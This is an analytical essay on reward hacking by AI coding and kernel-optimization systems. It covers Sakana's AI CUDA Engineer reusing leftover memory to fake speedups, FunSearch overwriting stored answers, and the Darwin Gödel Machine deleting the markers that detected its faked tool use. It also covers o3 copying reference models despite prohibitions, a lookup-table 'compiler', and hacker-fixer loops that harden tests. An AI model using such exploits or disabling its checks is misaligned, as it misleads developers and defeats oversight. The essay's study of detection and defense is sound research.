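### What the repair stops

The published measures give the least protection against the fault that led to the apology. Testing more input sizes and using a stricter tolerance don't stop a kernel from returning the answer PyTorch left in memory. The numerical verifier's prompt requires proof that the kernel writes every entry of its output, and a kernel that does nothing would fail this check. But this verifier was the least accurate of the three and can't veto a kernel. Protection against this fault therefore depends on the changes Sakana made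 to the harness in February. The September paper's list of ways models cheat includes deleted operations, hardcoded patterns and assumptions about weights, but not reused memory. Sakana has released the new harness, so outsiders can check how it handles reused memory.

Kernels that fit only the tested inputs are now much less likely to pass. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes Sakana's whole failure to the original test's weakness against such kernels, and argues that the test should have included input shapes held back from the search. This explanation fits the 51x diagonal kernel, which as printed can give wrong answers at some widths, but not the 124x kernel, whose constant output is correct at any size.

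The remedy for kernels like that one, where the task needs almost no work, is better tasks. Lange and colleagues provide these in robust-kbench, and less reliably in the filtered KernelBench, where they did not publish a list for the 50 whole networks.

A stronger search could look for other gaps in the evaluation. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), 67 of the roughly 4,000 kernels that AI agents submitted saved the correct answer during the correctness check and replayed it during timing. Sakana's new harness, robust-kbench, also separates checking from timing. Unless it changes the inputs between timed runs, a kernel could do the work once during the warm-up and return a stored copy 2,000 times. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) argues more broadly that testing a kernel by itself can't fully capture how it behaves inside a complete program, and robust-kbench still tests kernels by themselves.

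The verifiers can be exploited too. The verifier model, o4-mini, is also one of the models that write the kernels, so it may miss its own mistakes. The verifiers' votes are not fed back into the search directly, but only kernels they rank highly can become examples for later rounds, which favors code that looks correct to a language model. Language-model judges can also flag legitimate code. When they flagged six kernels in *KernelBench-Verified*, a manual review found that four were real hacks and two were ordinary optimizations.

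There is little independent evidence on any of this. The supplement to the September paper has the heading "NeurIPS 2025 Submission" and a stray sentence about revising the manuscript to add detail, which reads like a reply to reviewers. The public record shows only one version of the paper and no acceptance by a conference or journal. No outside group appears to have tested robust-kbench by trying to cheat it. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* reports such a test of a different defense, which cut the share of hacked entries in live programming competitions from 3.45 percent to 0.37 percent.

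## The same failure in other research and optimization systems

Google DeepMind probably ran into this failure before Sakana AI did. Its FunSearch system, which the company described in 2023, runs an evolutionary search much like the AI CUDA Engineer's, in which a language model writes programs and an automated evaluator scores them. FunSearch is best known for its work on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound.

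### Overwritten answers and idle kernels

Alexander Novikov, one of the FunSearch researchers, described its exploits to Dharna and colleagues for their 2026 collection. On some problems, the evaluator compared a program's output with a stored correct answer. Novikov said FunSearch "figured out the address of memory where the golden answer lives" and changed what was there to make the answer easier to match.

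Suppose the stored answer is 47 and a program can only produce 0. The check subtracts one from the other, gets 47 and rejects the program. If the program first overwrites the stored answer with 0, the difference is 0 and the program passes, however strict the tolerance. The kernel that wrongly passed Sakana's test returned an old copy of the stored answer without changing the original, which can happen by accident. Overwriting the answer by accident is harder, because the program has to contain code that finds it.

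Novikov also saw programs exploit the scoring code by changing their own input arguments, returning complex numbers where the code was written for ordinary decimals, or returning lists of identical values that triggered an edge case. Novikov thinks reward hacking is especially likely when a system asks a language model for code and judges that code by running it.

This is one researcher's recollection, without dates, counts or code. The cap set record doesn't depend on it, since anyone can check a cap set by looking for three points in a line. The account is still useful because Novikov called the models "very simple" and attributed FunSearch's creativity to hill climbing, which means keeping whatever change raises the score. If that also explains the exploits, a system can find them without a clever model, given enough attempts and a score to improve.

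Other teams that use AI to write GPU kernels have seen similar failures. Some agents tested in *SOL-ExecBench* sent their work to a background thread that the timer did not cover. Others returned a placeholder that did its arithmetic only when the correctness check compared it with the reference, so the timed part did none of the arithmetic. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists fake solutions that appeared during training, including one that called PyTorch's own routine and passed the result through a custom kernel that left it unchanged.

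*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write CUDA kernels, offers an explanation of how training strengthens such tricks. A small model often failed to write any correct kernel for a task, so only attempts that copied the PyTorch reference earned a reward, and training pushed the model towards copying. The researchers switched to a larger model, which could complete more tasks without copying, but this did not solve the problem. On tasks that required merging several operations into one kernel, the larger model merged the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's functional operators.

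### An agent that removed the check on itself

Sakana AI met the problem again in 2025, in a system that edits its own code. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the system, which Sakana AI developed with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent changes its own code, the system scores the new version on programming benchmarks, and later changes start from an archive of versions. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

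The agent sometimes pretended to use its tools. In one case, it wrote a log that showed unit tests passing when none had run. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so it later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers tested whether the system could fix this itself. They wrote a function that scored how well a version avoided inventing tool use, and asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to raise that score. The function relied on markers the researchers had added to detect fake tool use. Many of the resulting versions did reduce the problem. Some instead removed the markers, which the instructions explicitly forbade, so the function could no longer detect invented tool calls and counted this as success. One of these versions got a perfect score.

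The researchers noticed because the system records every change and which version each new version came from. Sakana AI says this case is easy to detect but that more work is needed to stop a model from attempting it at all.

This is firmer evidence than anything known about The AI Scientist's time limit, because here there was an instruction and the agent's code broke it. The announcement doesn't give the number of versions that did this. The case is also weak evidence that the problem extends beyond Sakana, since Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Clune had all worked on The AI Scientist.

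### How often it happens

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measured the failure in a loop similar to the AI CUDA Engineer's. The researchers work at Weco AI, which builds research agents. They used 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems in scheduling, packing and similar subjects. Three models proposed code edits for 100 steps, and a search kept building on the edits that raised a public score.

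The researchers also computed a private score that was not available to the search. For the contest problems, the public score came from a limited sample of test cases and the private score from the full set. For kernels, the public score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network with the kernel inside it. A run counted as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

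By this definition, 73.8 percent of the kernel runs and 46.8 percent of the contest runs were reward hacking. Those figures cover five configurations, four of which asked the model to review its own work. Without any such review, the rates for each model were:

| Model | Kernel tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

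Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on contest problems, and GPT-5.1-Codex has the reverse pattern. The contest figures come from only ten problems and vary a lot between runs, so the reversal may be partly noise. Longer searches widened the gap between the share of kernel tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100.

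These rates are best read as how often a better test score failed to carry over to actual use, not as the share of kernels that cheat. Suppose an operation takes up 5 percent of a network's training time. A kernel that legitimately doubles the operation's speed shortens the whole run by 2.5 percent, a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 1.03x, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. That kernel would count as a hack if the private measurement came out at 1.0x or below. A kernel that did the forward pass correctly but broke in training would also count, although KernelBench asks only for the forward pass.

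METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), by Zhong, Segal and colleagues, gives the RE-Bench rate as 30.4 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to exploit and may have prompted o3 to try. METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software around the model was different.

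A software engineer later ran o3 ten times on RE-Bench's most hackable task, which asks for a faster training script that still produces nearly the same trained model. The obvious cheat is to copy the finished reference model and skip the training. A language-model judge marked all ten runs as cheating. The engineer then added a sentence telling o3 that it could not copy the reference model and had to train its own. Neither this nor a longer, clearer prompt reduced the count, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut it to three in ten. Ten runs and a lightly checked judge can't support a precise rate, but the results make it hard to blame o3's behavior on unclear instructions.

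Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found far lower rates in *EVILGENIE*. They gave coding agents difficult contest problems in a folder where the agents could edit the test files. On 145 ordinary problems, Codex with GPT-5 wrote test answers into its code once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a test file once. On about a fifth of the problems, Claude Code also submitted a shortcut that handled only some inputs, which the researchers counted separately.

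Nine more problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers. One asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. The three agents hardcoded answers to four, three and two of these nine problems, respectively. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the one in *Kevin*, where the model cheated when it could not get a reward honestly. NIST describes benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic deliberately built with impossible tasks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

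NIST also reports that the company Scale AI caught some of the models it evaluated looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking one website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15 percent. NIST points out that such loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the intent of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't.

### Models from late 2026

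The models in these studies date from 2025, and results have since become more uneven. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested nine newer models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui removed the known ways for answers to leak and cut off the network, so cheating could not succeed, then counted the models' attempts to cheat.

Nearly all of the eight models other than Claude, among them GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, tried to find the existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on harder tasks. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the answer might still be somewhere on the machine. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8 on only one task, and thinks its actions there were ordinary engineering.

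Gui's counts for the other models may be too high because they include things an honest programmer might do, such as looking through the software installed on a machine. Gui did not test any GPT models, and the agents could only read the code and propose a plan. Gui attributes the behavior to training environments that leaked their answers, which is plausible, but the study did not examine the models' training. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a strong coding model need not behave this way on hard tasks. Users had earlier caught Claude models finding answers in a similar way, but Gui considers that resolved in recent versions.

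### Hidden tests

The simplest defense is to hide some of the tests from the system, so that a program that has memorized the visible answers should fail the rest. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases for each problem and found that this added little to what a language-model judge caught by reading the code. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they missed an edge case.

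The Weco researchers used hidden tests in a harder benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to write 30 substantial programs, from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features as a real user would. All the agents did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was wider for longer programs and for weaker models.

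The most flagrant case came from a search on a C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it selected submissions by their scores on the visible tests.

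Most of the gap in *SpecBench* comes from ordinary faults. The researchers found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose features worked separately but not together. Outside the benchmark, they also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, and found a gap of 14.5 points. The compiler handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, a case nobody had tested. Stronger models do better on *SpecBench* because they write more complete programs, which closes the gap. NIST reports that stronger models cheat more on impossible tasks, which no amount of skill can solve honestly.

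Adding harder visible tests narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

Hidden tests can also decide which changes a search keeps. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote its own research software for eight days. Each version worked on a set of tasks using public scores, and the search kept a version only if it did better on private data it had not seen. The search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

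The researchers then gave the agents kernel tasks, which had not been used in the selection, and used the finished kernels to train three networks. Of 38 kernel-and-network pairs, 21 (55 percent) counted as reward hacking for the first version and 12 (32 percent) for the last. The count was 15 (39 percent) for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The improvement over the first version is probably real, but the lead over the engineers' agent may be luck. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused the drop, and about a third of the last version's pairs still failed to carry over to training.

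They also report that the system repaired a broken test instead of exploiting it. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final version added a patch to prevent this. The edit is more welcome than the ones in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a crash presumably gave the agent a bad score, so the repair raised the score too. This case therefore doesn't show what the agent would have done if the repair had lowered its score.

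### Self-review and locked files

Four of the configurations in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* showed the model its own history of edits and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, a warning went into its later prompts, but its reward still came from the same public score. On kernels, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5 percent to 61.5 percent when each step had a 15 percent chance of triggering a review, and to 59.1 percent when every new best score triggered one. With a 10 or 20 percent chance, the rate did not fall. There is no obvious reason for 15 percent to work when 10 and 20 do not, so chance differences between runs may matter more than the setting. On the contest problems, reviewing every new best score raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

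*Infinity Machine* deals with tampering more directly by locking the evaluation files. The scoring code can be kept where the agent can't write to it, or the harness can recompute the score from a clean copy and ignore the agent's reported score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent was able to delete its markers because it had access to them.

Locking the files would have helped less in other cases. Gabor and colleagues found five clear hacks on ordinary problems. One changed a test file, and the other four put answers into the solution itself. FunSearch changed the answer in memory, which a file lock does not protect. Gui's environment had locks everywhere, but most of the models kept trying. Gui cites audits in which cutting off the network did not end the attempts, but prompts that named the forbidden routes reduced them. In the experiment with o3, however, naming the forbidden route made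 no difference.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Designers usually learn about a loophole after somebody has used it, but Zhong and colleagues looked for loopholes in advance. They told three strong models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass the tests for 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without doing the tasks. The models could not see the test code. A language-model judge then separated the hacks from legitimate solutions, and the researchers checked the first 49 tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

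The models hacked 323 of the tasks, or 16 percent. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and the test ran a standard program to list the available sizes. The agent replaced that program with a script that printed the three sizes. The researchers had told the models to cheat, so the 16 percent measures how many of the tasks could be hacked, not how often models cheat unprompted. It is also a minimum, because later models may hack tasks that these three could not.

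To repair such tests, the researchers built a loop of three language-model agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the test code to block that exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new test rejects the honest solution, the system discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.
4. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

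The hacker could read the test code, unlike the agents that the test was meant to stop. This helped it find exploits that attempts without it missed. On one KernelBench task, the hacker searched the program's memory for the PyTorch baseline and made it do extra work before each timing. Speedup is measured against the baseline, so slowing the baseline raised the recorded speedup to 93,862x. None of 49 attempts without the test code found this trick. Fixes that applied to shared test code went into a common store, so a fix from one task could protect the others.

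Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then attacked the repaired tests with stronger models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of honest solutions that the tests accepted.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks with a published exploit as a hint | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
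| KernelBench: Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks with a published exploit as a hint | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

The zero success rates are impressive, but the tests behind them were narrow. They covered one task, multiplying two square matrices, on the reasoning that the 100 single-operation tasks share the same test code. An attack counted as a success only if it recorded a speedup of at least 12x, so a kernel that faked a 5x speedup would count as blocked. With only 49 unhinted attacks per model, a true success rate of 2 percent would still produce no successes more than a third of the time.

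The loop's final output for KernelBench also rejected every honest kernel. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which did not use PyTorch's standard method for loading custom kernels. The fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, and the loop did not detect the problem. After the run, the researchers showed a model the rejected solutions and asked it to relax the rules, which restored the 98 percent. One of the rules it relaxed had required each test run to have its own process, which broke some honest kernels.

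Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks with little test code in common, is the more realistic test of the method. There the method more than halved the unhinted attacks, but the repaired tests also rejected more honest work. Some tasks could not be repaired. One asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover its contents. An ordinary deletion leaves the same traces inside the container, so no test running there can detect whether the agent overwrote the file first.

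## What the two episodes are evidence of

The models in the hacker-fixer experiments cheated because researchers told them to, but nobody told the models in Sakana's two systems to cheat. There are three main explanations for what Sakana's models did. A model may have misread its task. A search may have kept a lucky error because it scored well. Or a model may have a disposition, meaning a tendency that shows up across tasks, to knowingly take unintended routes.

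### What each explanation predicts

If a model misreads its task, its stated reason for an edit should misdescribe the task, and the mistake should hurt the result about as often as it helps. Clearer wording of the task should prevent most such mistakes.

If a search keeps accidental errors because they score well, the faulty programs should look like honest attempts with a bug. They should be rare among all the candidates but common among the highest-scoring ones, and the models' reasoning should not mention the test. Telling the models not to cheat should change little, because the bugs are unintentional. Closing the gap in the test should end the exploit that relied on it.

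If a model takes unintended routes knowingly, it should sometimes mention the test or the shortcut in its reasoning. It should cheat more when honest work is hard, and it should try another route after someone closes the first. The behavior should also appear in other tasks with other tests.

The explanations can overlap, since a search keeps a shortcut whether it was deliberate or accidental. "Knowingly" is also ambiguous, because a model can know that a shortcut exists without knowing that the designers would object to it. The behavior looks like cheating only if the model knows they would object.

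### How rarely a model has to slip

The lucky-error explanation needs very few errors. If 1 candidate in 1,000 has an accidental bug that scores as a huge speedup, only about 4 percent of tasks get a false winner, but the chance of at least one somewhere grows quickly with the size of the search. For *n* candidates and a bug rate of *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Candidates | Equivalent in the February search, at 40 per task | Chance of at least one false speedup |
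|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 tasks | 8% |
| 1,000 | 25 tasks | 63% |
| 3,000 | 75 tasks | 95% |
| 10,000 | all 250 tasks | over 99.99% |

Selection then ranks the false kernel first for its task. Announcing the largest speedups across all the tasks adds a second round of selection, so an error that affects 0.1 percent of candidates can account for most of the headline results. Optimizing a flawed measure thus produces a false claim, whether or not any model intended it.

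The bug rate can also be estimated from the number of false winners. Two of Sakana's advertised speedups, 147x and 381x, shrank to ordinary values in the revised report. If those were the only false winners among the 250 tasks, about 1 in 5,000 candidates had the bug. Sakana has not published a count, and its phrase "a small percentage of cases" could mean a much higher rate. If 1 percent of candidates had the bug, about a third of the tasks would have had at least one buggy candidate.

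The formula treats candidates as independent, but candidates for one task come from the same few models and share examples, so their errors probably cluster. Fewer tasks would then have a false kernel, but those tasks would have several. Once one false kernel enters the prompts, copies become more likely.

The translation stage is some evidence that the exploits were accidental. Lange and colleagues note that their translation prompts did not ask for speed. DeepSeek-R1's translations still ran up to 112x faster than PyTorch on a task that normalizes values and then averages them, and 59x faster on a task whose answer is always the same constant. The later paper lists both tasks as contaminated. The February report doesn't explain how the two kernels worked, but a model has no obvious reason to fake a speed that nobody requested. However, the prompts did warn of thorough testing, which weakens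 this evidence. A model that cared only about passing the test might have skipped the work for that reason, with the speed as a by-product.

Selection can produce behavior that looks like concealment. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues with small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To block mutations that made copying faster, the researchers tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test environment by its inputs and stop copying there. The programs contained no language model and did no reasoning, so behavior that seems designed to fool a test isn't enough to establish intent.

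The same arithmetic applies more loosely to The AI Scientist. It completed 317 ideas with up to five rounds of experiments each, which allows for roughly 1,500 edits. An odd edit that a model makes once in 1,000 tries would have a 78 percent chance of appearing at least once. The system did not rank these edits by score, but people chose the strangest ones to write about, which has a similar effect on what readers see.

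### Observations that would separate the explanations

Four kinds of observation would help. The public record has little of any of them.

| Observation | The AI Scientist | The AI CUDA Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | Screenshots of two edits with the stated reasons; no matching logs | Printed for three honest ResNet18 kernels; for false kernels, only comments in the code |
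| Behavior after an explicit prohibition | No reported test | No reported test; prompts asked for correct results but did not forbid exploiting the check |
| Recurrence once the flaw is fixed | No reported rerun | Contaminated tasks still inflated scores in September 2025; no count for the memory exploit |
| Transfer to other tasks | No counts by template or model | No published count, though the kernel archive would allow one |

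The missing reasoning for the AI CUDA Engineer is frustrating because much of it probably existed. The search prompts included earlier kernels and the thinking behind them, and the February report prints three such "thoughts" from the ResNet18 run. The report's description of the public archive mentions code, profiling data, error messages and speedups, but no thoughts.

The nearest substitute is the code comment in the 124x kernel, which shows that the model knew about the shortcut. It doesn't show that the model thought the shortcut was unwelcome, and the answer was correct for the task as written. The unused convolution in the code that Lange and colleagues print looks like a leftover from a line-by-line translation in which the model noticed the simplification only at the last step. But the published material doesn't rule out that the model left it in to make the kernel look complete.

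Code alone can sometimes show whether an exploit was deliberate. A kernel that returns PyTorch's leftover answer may simply fail to write its output, which is an easy mistake. The "compiler" that Zhao and colleagues found, with its 2,900-line table of stored answers, is very hard to write by mistake. They classed such deliberate exploits as rare after inspecting the programs, without relying on the models' reasoning. Dharna and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can trust what a model writes about its thinking. Written reasoning with no sign of cheating therefore would not show that an exploit was accidental, although an explicit plan to fool the test would be strong evidence that it was deliberate.

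An experiment with prohibitions would be more informative, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has a suitable design. It modifies 89 command-line tasks around two known loopholes, a hidden solution and readable tests, and uses watcher programs to record whether an agent exploits either. It then varies the instructions, from a general request not to hack, through clues about the unwanted behavior, to a ban on a known loophole. Clear instructions should eliminate exploits caused by a misreading but barely change the rate of accidental ones. If an agent keeps using a loophole that the instructions name and forbid, neither explanation fits well.

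The tests of o3 came close to this. It kept copying the reference model when told not to, but did so much less often when threatened with disqualification. Since a bug would not respond to a threat, this is fairly good evidence that o3 acted knowingly, though the sample was tiny and the tests give no direct evidence about the older models in Sakana's systems.

The closest evidence on kernels comes from an experiment with another purpose. In the self-improvement run by Srikanth and colleagues, the final agent hacked less than its predecessors. Its code-writing prompts had all come to include a fixed reminder that a private score the model could not see would judge its solutions, and that it should prefer robust approaches. The reminder may have contributed to the drop in hacking, but the agent had changed in many other ways. One change was a rule against lucky wins, which penalized candidates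 whose scores were far from the median of the top ones. That rule never affected which candidate the agent chose, because the penalty left their order the same.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after it patches the known ones. This does not clearly show that the model looks for loopholes, because a blind search that keeps whatever scores well would produce the same pattern. It would be more useful to know what share of candidate kernels exploit the new gap. A high share from the first round, before any false kernel could serve as an example, would be hard to explain as luck.

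Someone could still measure transfer by taking the 17,481 kernels in the archive that Sakana counted as correct, running each one *before* PyTorch, and seeing which fail. The September paper allows about a minute to compile a kernel and two minutes to check it, so testing them all would take about 36 days on one GPU or nine days on four. False kernels scattered thinly over many tasks would suggest bugs, while a concentration in tasks where real gains are hard to achieve would be more suspicious. The shared examples could also cause some of that concentration.

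The archive has been only partly checked so far. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* covered 59 problems, and its reviewers judged the code without running it. The paper also says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the archive, whereas Lange and colleagues describe a mixture of four models. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, nobody can use the archive to compare the models.

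The available evidence is consistent with the relaunch being a misreading, the longer time limit reflecting a shallow understanding of the task, and the memory exploit being an accident that the search kept. The case that either system acted knowingly is weak, partly because nobody published the evidence that could have supported it.

### The argument that this is alignment evidence

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The argument that these episodes bear on it has four premises:

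1. AI safety writers predicted this kind of failure.
2. It arose although nobody had trained the models on the flawed score.
3. The developers missed it.
4. It grows with search and capability.

The conclusion is that more capable systems will fail in the same way more often, including where their developers don't notice.

This kind of failure was predicted. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the exploitation of loopholes in rewards in 2016, and Dharna and colleagues collect older cases. But the prediction was easy to make, because programmers have always known that a bad test lets bad programs through. The AI CUDA Engineer's failure is therefore hardly evidence for the views of people who worry about AI over those of people who don't. A defender can reply that some people expected otherwise, because they thought models trained on human writing would do a task as a person would mean it.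 Sakana's prompts asked for the "exact same operation", and some kernels didn't perform it. If those kernels were bugs, though, they show only that the models sometimes write bad code, which everyone already knew.

Reward hacking was "prevalent" in *Kevin*, whose developers trained their model on 180 KernelBench tasks, but search without training can also exploit a flawed scorer. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A second model scored the responses, and the search found prompts that led it to label safe responses unsafe. These useless prompts filled the archive of supposedly successful attacks until the researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared responses.

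The objection is that the models may have learned to game tests before Sakana used them, since developers commonly teach such models to code with reinforcement learning. But the failure doesn't require that habit, because a bug in 1 candidate out of 5,000 is enough. If an accident is enough, though, the episode supports only a claim about specifying goals, not one about what the models learned to aim at, which is the part of alignment that worries many people most.

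Only the AI CUDA Engineer's developers missed the failure. The AI Scientist's developers noticed its edits and published them. A critic can fairly blame carelessness in the AI CUDA Engineer's case, since METR had caught the same memory exploit before publishing, and Sakana could have exposed it by running its best kernels before PyTorch. One reply is that real developers will sometimes be careless, and a safety case that assumes they won't is not much use. This reply has some merit, but it makes the episode evidence about ordinary diligence. A test of the limits of oversight would need a false result that competent checkers examined and still accepted.

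The last premise matters most for the future, and its parts need to be considered separately. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* supports the part about search, since it found that the rate of reward hacking more than doubled between 10 and 100 steps. *SpecBench* gives more mixed evidence. Longer searches did not close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst cases often got worse, but the typical gap stayed fairly flat under one method, which always builds on the best version so far. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the choice of method mattered less than the capability of the model.

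Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, though none reached zero. But according to NIST, they cheat more on impossible tasks, and the NetHack agent found a loophole that weaker agents had missed. Greater capability apparently reduces a model's need to cheat on tasks it can do honestly, but also makes it better at cheating when it can't do the work.

The selection criterion also seems to matter, since Srikanth and colleagues selected on hidden data and saw less hacking, while Sakana selected on the check that every candidate had already faced. A narrower, defensible version of the premise is that false results grow with search when the search selects on a flawed score. This version still covers the AI CUDA Engineer and probably most cheap automated research.

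### Models, whole systems and human oversight

The two episodes show very little about models. Four models from three companies wrote the AI CUDA Engineer's candidates, and the public record doesn't identify which of them wrote the false kernels. o3-mini found the fault in one kernel when Lucas Beyer asked it to, but that doesn't show that the model that wrote the kernel knew about the fault while writing it. Cases such as the o3 runs or the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent are better evidence for the claim that models have a disposition to cheat.

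The evidence about whole systems is much stronger. A model that produces a misleading bug once in 5,000 programs is an excellent programmer by most standards, a check that rejects nearly every wrong kernel is decent, and keeping the fastest program that passes is a sensible way to search. Together they made a false record speedup almost inevitable. Testing the language models separately for honesty would not have predicted this, and neither would testing the harness on a handful of typical kernels. Developers have to test the complete loop with as many candidates as they plan to run, and examine the highest-scoring ones most closely.

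The two episodes are mixed evidence about human oversight. The AI Scientist's runaway processes and terabyte of files were a nuisance, so its operators had a reason to investigate. The AI CUDA Engineer's 150x speedup was the result Sakana wanted, so the company had less reason to investigate. Outsiders caught the problem within two days because Sakana had released the kernels and anyone with the right GPU could run them. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed its odd edits themselves, but they did not release the matching logs, and people still can't settle what those edits did.

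Both episodes are known only because someone noticed them. The speedups that were found to be false were either too large to be physically possible or strange enough to prompt a second look. A false 1.8x speedup on an obscure operation would not have drawn attention, and the record contains no estimate of how many of these there were.

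## Why the episodes were handled as a blooper and a withdrawn claim

Sakana AI linked The AI Scientist's edits to AI safety in its first announcement, and it called the kernel exploits reward hacking in its apology. Safety writers argued about The AI Scientist at length but wrote very little about the kernels, even though that was the case in which a false result reached the public. The usual short account is that Sakana laughed off the edits, retracted the kernel speedups, and heard little from people who worry about AI safety, but much of that is wrong.

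### A section headed "Bloopers"

Sakana AI's announcement described the relaunch and the longer time limit in a section headed "The AI Scientist Bloopers". The section followed a list of limitations, such as unreadable graphs and trouble comparing the size of two numbers, and contained a few sentences, the screenshots, and a remark that sandboxing could mitigate the problem. The announcement twice referred readers to the paper for the "AI safety implications". In the paper, Lu and colleagues put the incidents in a section on limitations and ethical considerations. They covered the implications in essentially one sentence, with a reference to an older collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, and then discussed the benefits of having had no guardrails.

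The announcement follows the bloopers with a serious passage on alignment. In it, Sakana AI warned that a system like this, with access to automated biology laboratories, could create dangerous viruses before its overseers realized, and concluded that the field must "immediately prioritize" learning to align such systems. The passage doesn't mention the edits described just above it. The company seems to have taken a hypothetical future system seriously while treating the misbehavior it had seen as humor.

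The joke also suited a product launch. The announcement says the system made the edits "to increase its chance of success", which makes the system sound resourceful.

### Jokes and alarm

The news reached general readers the next day through *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024), a post on Slashdot, a news discussion site for programmers. The headline said the model had modified its code, while Sakana wrote only that the system "tried to modify" its code to extend the limit. Nobody has established whether the experiment got the extra time.

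Most commenters were unimpressed. Several joked about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and one remarked that people used to call infinite recursion a bug. Others blamed the developers for setting no boundaries, or for letting a program change code and then publishing whatever it did. One called the story clickbait, arguing that the model had no limits on what it could edit and that extending a timeout is the laziest way to fix one. This is roughly the argument that nostalgebraist made in detail on LessWrong. The same commenter also claimed that Sakana had never described the behavior as unexpected, which is mistaken, because the announcement lists the edits among "interesting and unexpected things". A few commenters were worried, including one who argued that automation doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous.

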